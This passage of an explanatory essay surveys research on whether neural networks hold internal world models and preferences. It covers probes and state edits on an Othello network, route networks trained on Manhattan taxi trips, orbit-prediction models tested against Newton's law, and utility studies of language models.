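Pimentel and Cotterell suggest measuring how much information a probe can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With unlimited examples, a strong probe could work everything out from the original sentence and would not need the network. With few examples, the amount it can extract depends on how much of this processing the network has already done.

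### The board inside the Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study to use probes to look for a map. Its setting is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every move must flip at least one disc.

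Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as "C4", and had to predict the next one. They did not give it a board, the rules or even the fact that C4 is below B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy on the rest. When tested on games with all four openings, that copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

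They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best of the stronger probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

The next experiment tested whether the network used this board. Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation, adjusted its internal state until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and let the calculation continue. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also cut errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game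 could reach, which the network could not have seen in training.

Editing a network's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it with a probe, because an edit can show whether the network uses the information. Suppose a ship's position is recorded in both the captain's logbook and the autopilot's memory. Someone could learn the position from either, but only changing the figure in the autopilot's memory would turn the ship. A change in behaviour isn't enough on its own, since damaging a network would also change its moves. After the edit, however, the Othello network's moves became the right ones for the altered board.

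Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had probed the network for slightly the wrong categories. A linear probe that classified discs as black or white was right only about 75 per cent of the time, but one that classified them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent was right more than 99 per cent of the time on the same network. The network seems to represent discs as "mine" and "yours", with the labels swapping after every move. Using these categories, adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's state was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board.

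They also found that the network's internal board does not explain everything it does. Late in a game, the network often settled on the legal moves before the full board could be read from its calculation. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed its late moves to match, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

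Newman objected that structure alone doesn't determine which relations it represents. The edits partly answer this objection, because the researchers chose to look for a board but didn't choose how the network encoded it or what would happen when they changed that encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as "ideally a homomorphism", which is a mapping of this sort. In this case, the network's own use of the mapping determines which relations count.

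### Good directions and an impossible map

Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a network has a model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

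Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, east", but no map. One network learned from shortest routes, and 97 per cent of the routes it produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from random walks, in which the taxi wanders. Both almost always predicted legal turns.

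Vafa and colleagues' main test checked whether a network allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same corner. It should, because a taxi's options don't depend on how it got there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers forced detours by replacing a tenth of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-routes network's share of valid routes fell from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. The random-walks network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

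Finally, they tried to reconstruct a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Their method added a false street only when no real one would fit. Even so, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers across several blocks. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map made from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

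This conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a preprint from September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same network's internal states and found a good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's state at least nine times out of ten when the taxi was there. They also took two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns, and edited the network's state to move the taxi from one to the other. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then produced the correct turn for the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of trials when they used random intersections.

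Beckmann and colleagues found that the network drove through buildings despite having a good map because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections with a list of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which hardly ever occurred in training, the pattern for the taxi's true position becomes faint, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that is legal at the other intersection but may be impossible at the taxi's true position. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns, so many of these errors still produce legal turns. Anyone who tried to reconstruct the network's map from its routes would wrongly attribute the impossible turns to a faulty map.

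When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a harsh detour test, in which three quarters of the turns were the network's least favoured legal ones, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so the explanation may not be complete.

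The 2024 conclusion holds up much better for the network that gave the best directions:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe recovers | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Average error when researchers steer its sense of direction | 26° | 18° |
| Success in the harsh detour test | 0% | 63% |

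The network trained on shortest routes represents the direction of the destination fairly well but has only a weak map of the streets. In 2024 a probe identified this network's current intersection 91 per cent of the time on ordinary routes, though that test is less demanding than the one in the table. The network with the good map often produces routes that wander and overshoot the destination, because its training routes did. Anyone who judged the two maps by the quality of the networks' directions would therefore pick the wrong one as better. The difference seems to come from the training data. Vafa and colleagues had found something similar in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

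### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and falls with the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

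Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact. They then trained it a little further on a new task, stating the force on each planet. If the network had already represented masses, distances and velocities the way Newton did, this task should have been easy, because the force is a simple function of them.

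The network's answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted those answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The strange formulas show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but the network did not necessarily contain five theories of gravity, because a formula search returns a formula even when the answers follow no simple law.

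This test measures how a network extends what it has learned to a new task, a demanding but reasonable standard if knowledge is supposed to serve many aims. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that are good at many goals, and the orbit network was trained for only one. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether models had progressed from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

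Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' setup made it difficult for the network to find Newton's law of gravitation, which depends on distance. The setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, so its representation of distance was inaccurate, and a circular orbit was represented as something more like a fuzzy cloud.

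Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more stable. They also varied how many past positions a network received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's state almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the probe scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks that received more positions made better predictions.

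On this evidence, a network can predict orbits well because it represents their shape, even though it would fail a test for Newton's forces. Elliptical orbits are as real as the forces, so a network that fails a probe for forces may still succeed because it accurately represents some other feature of how planets move.

The result with two positions is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who knows where a planet was and where it is now can guess that it will carry straight on by the same amount. The correction to this guess comes from the planet's acceleration:

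acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × present position + previous position) / (time between positions)².

Suppose a planet circles at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull there is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. Measured along the line from the sun, it was at 0.980 and is now at 1. If it carried straight on it would reach 1.020, but it goes to 0.980. The difference is −0.040, and dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. Force is mass times acceleration, so a network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues chose to give the network two positions because they knew Newton's law works this way, so part of what the network learned came from them. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun whose pull never varied, so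 the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass.

### What the researchers bring

In all these experiments, people decide what the probe will look for. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. The choice can change the conclusion. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped after the linear probe for black and white, they might have concluded that the Othello network had no simple map of the board.

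This is a problem for Flint. If a probe found no human psychology in his vacuum cleaner, the machine might have none, or it might divide people's behaviour into categories that no psychologist has thought of. If a strong probe found some, the probe might have computed it from the stored videos. Control tasks and edits could help rule that out, but someone would still have to know what to test for.

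The Othello network's map of the board works without a human reader, unlike a sailor's chart. Researchers needed a probe to discover the map, but the network was already using it to choose moves and would have continued to do so if nobody had built one. People's role in training is harder to dismiss. The map got its function from training, and the researchers supplied the games and decided that training would reward predicting the next move.

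### Language models that choose

Researchers have used similar methods to look for preferences in language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. They described two outcomes and asked the model which it preferred, then repeated the question with the options in reverse order. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers.

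Since a model does not always give the same answer, they treated each outcome's utility as varying around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1. The model should choose the first over the second 76 per cent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should then choose the first over the third 92 per cent of the time. A model with no settled ordering would have no reason to fit this pattern.

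Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. These models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the largest did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal states. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as valuing the lives of people in some countries more than others.

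These orderings are close to what Nesov meant by preference in 2009. However, a probe that reads a utility, like one that reads a board, doesn't show that what it reads guides the model's choices. To show that, researchers would have to change the utility and find that the choices changed to match.

Critics also doubt that such questions measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether language models have consistent cultural attitudes, and found that the attitudes the models seemed to express often changed with the format of the question. This partly conflicts with the results of Mazeika and colleagues, who varied the wording of their questions and reported similar utilities each time. But the studies covered different topics, and a model could rank some outcomes consistently but not others, as people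 do.

A model's stated preferences would be better evidence if they predicted what it did when a choice had a cost. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung tested this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). They compared models' stated preferences with the conversation topics the models chose in a virtual environment, and then added costs and rewards. The stated preferences often matched the choices, though more closely in some models than in others. The models also answered a questionnaire about their welfare inconsistently when it was reworded without changing its meaning. Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare.

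None of this settles whether a model feels anything. A spreadsheet that listed a utility for every outcome would pass any test of consistency, but hardly anyone thinks spreadsheets have feelings. People do have feelings and often fail such tests, like the person who started the 2009 thread and would not swap either of two things for the other. A language model's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe theirs.

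The experiments on maps are no more informative about feeling. If someone changes a disc from black to white in the Othello network's representation of the board, the same moves should follow whether or not the network has any experience of the board. Researchers who study blindsight can at least compare what a patient says about his blind field with what he says about the part he sees normally. A similar comparison for neural networks would require a network that indisputably has experiences, and researchers don't have one.
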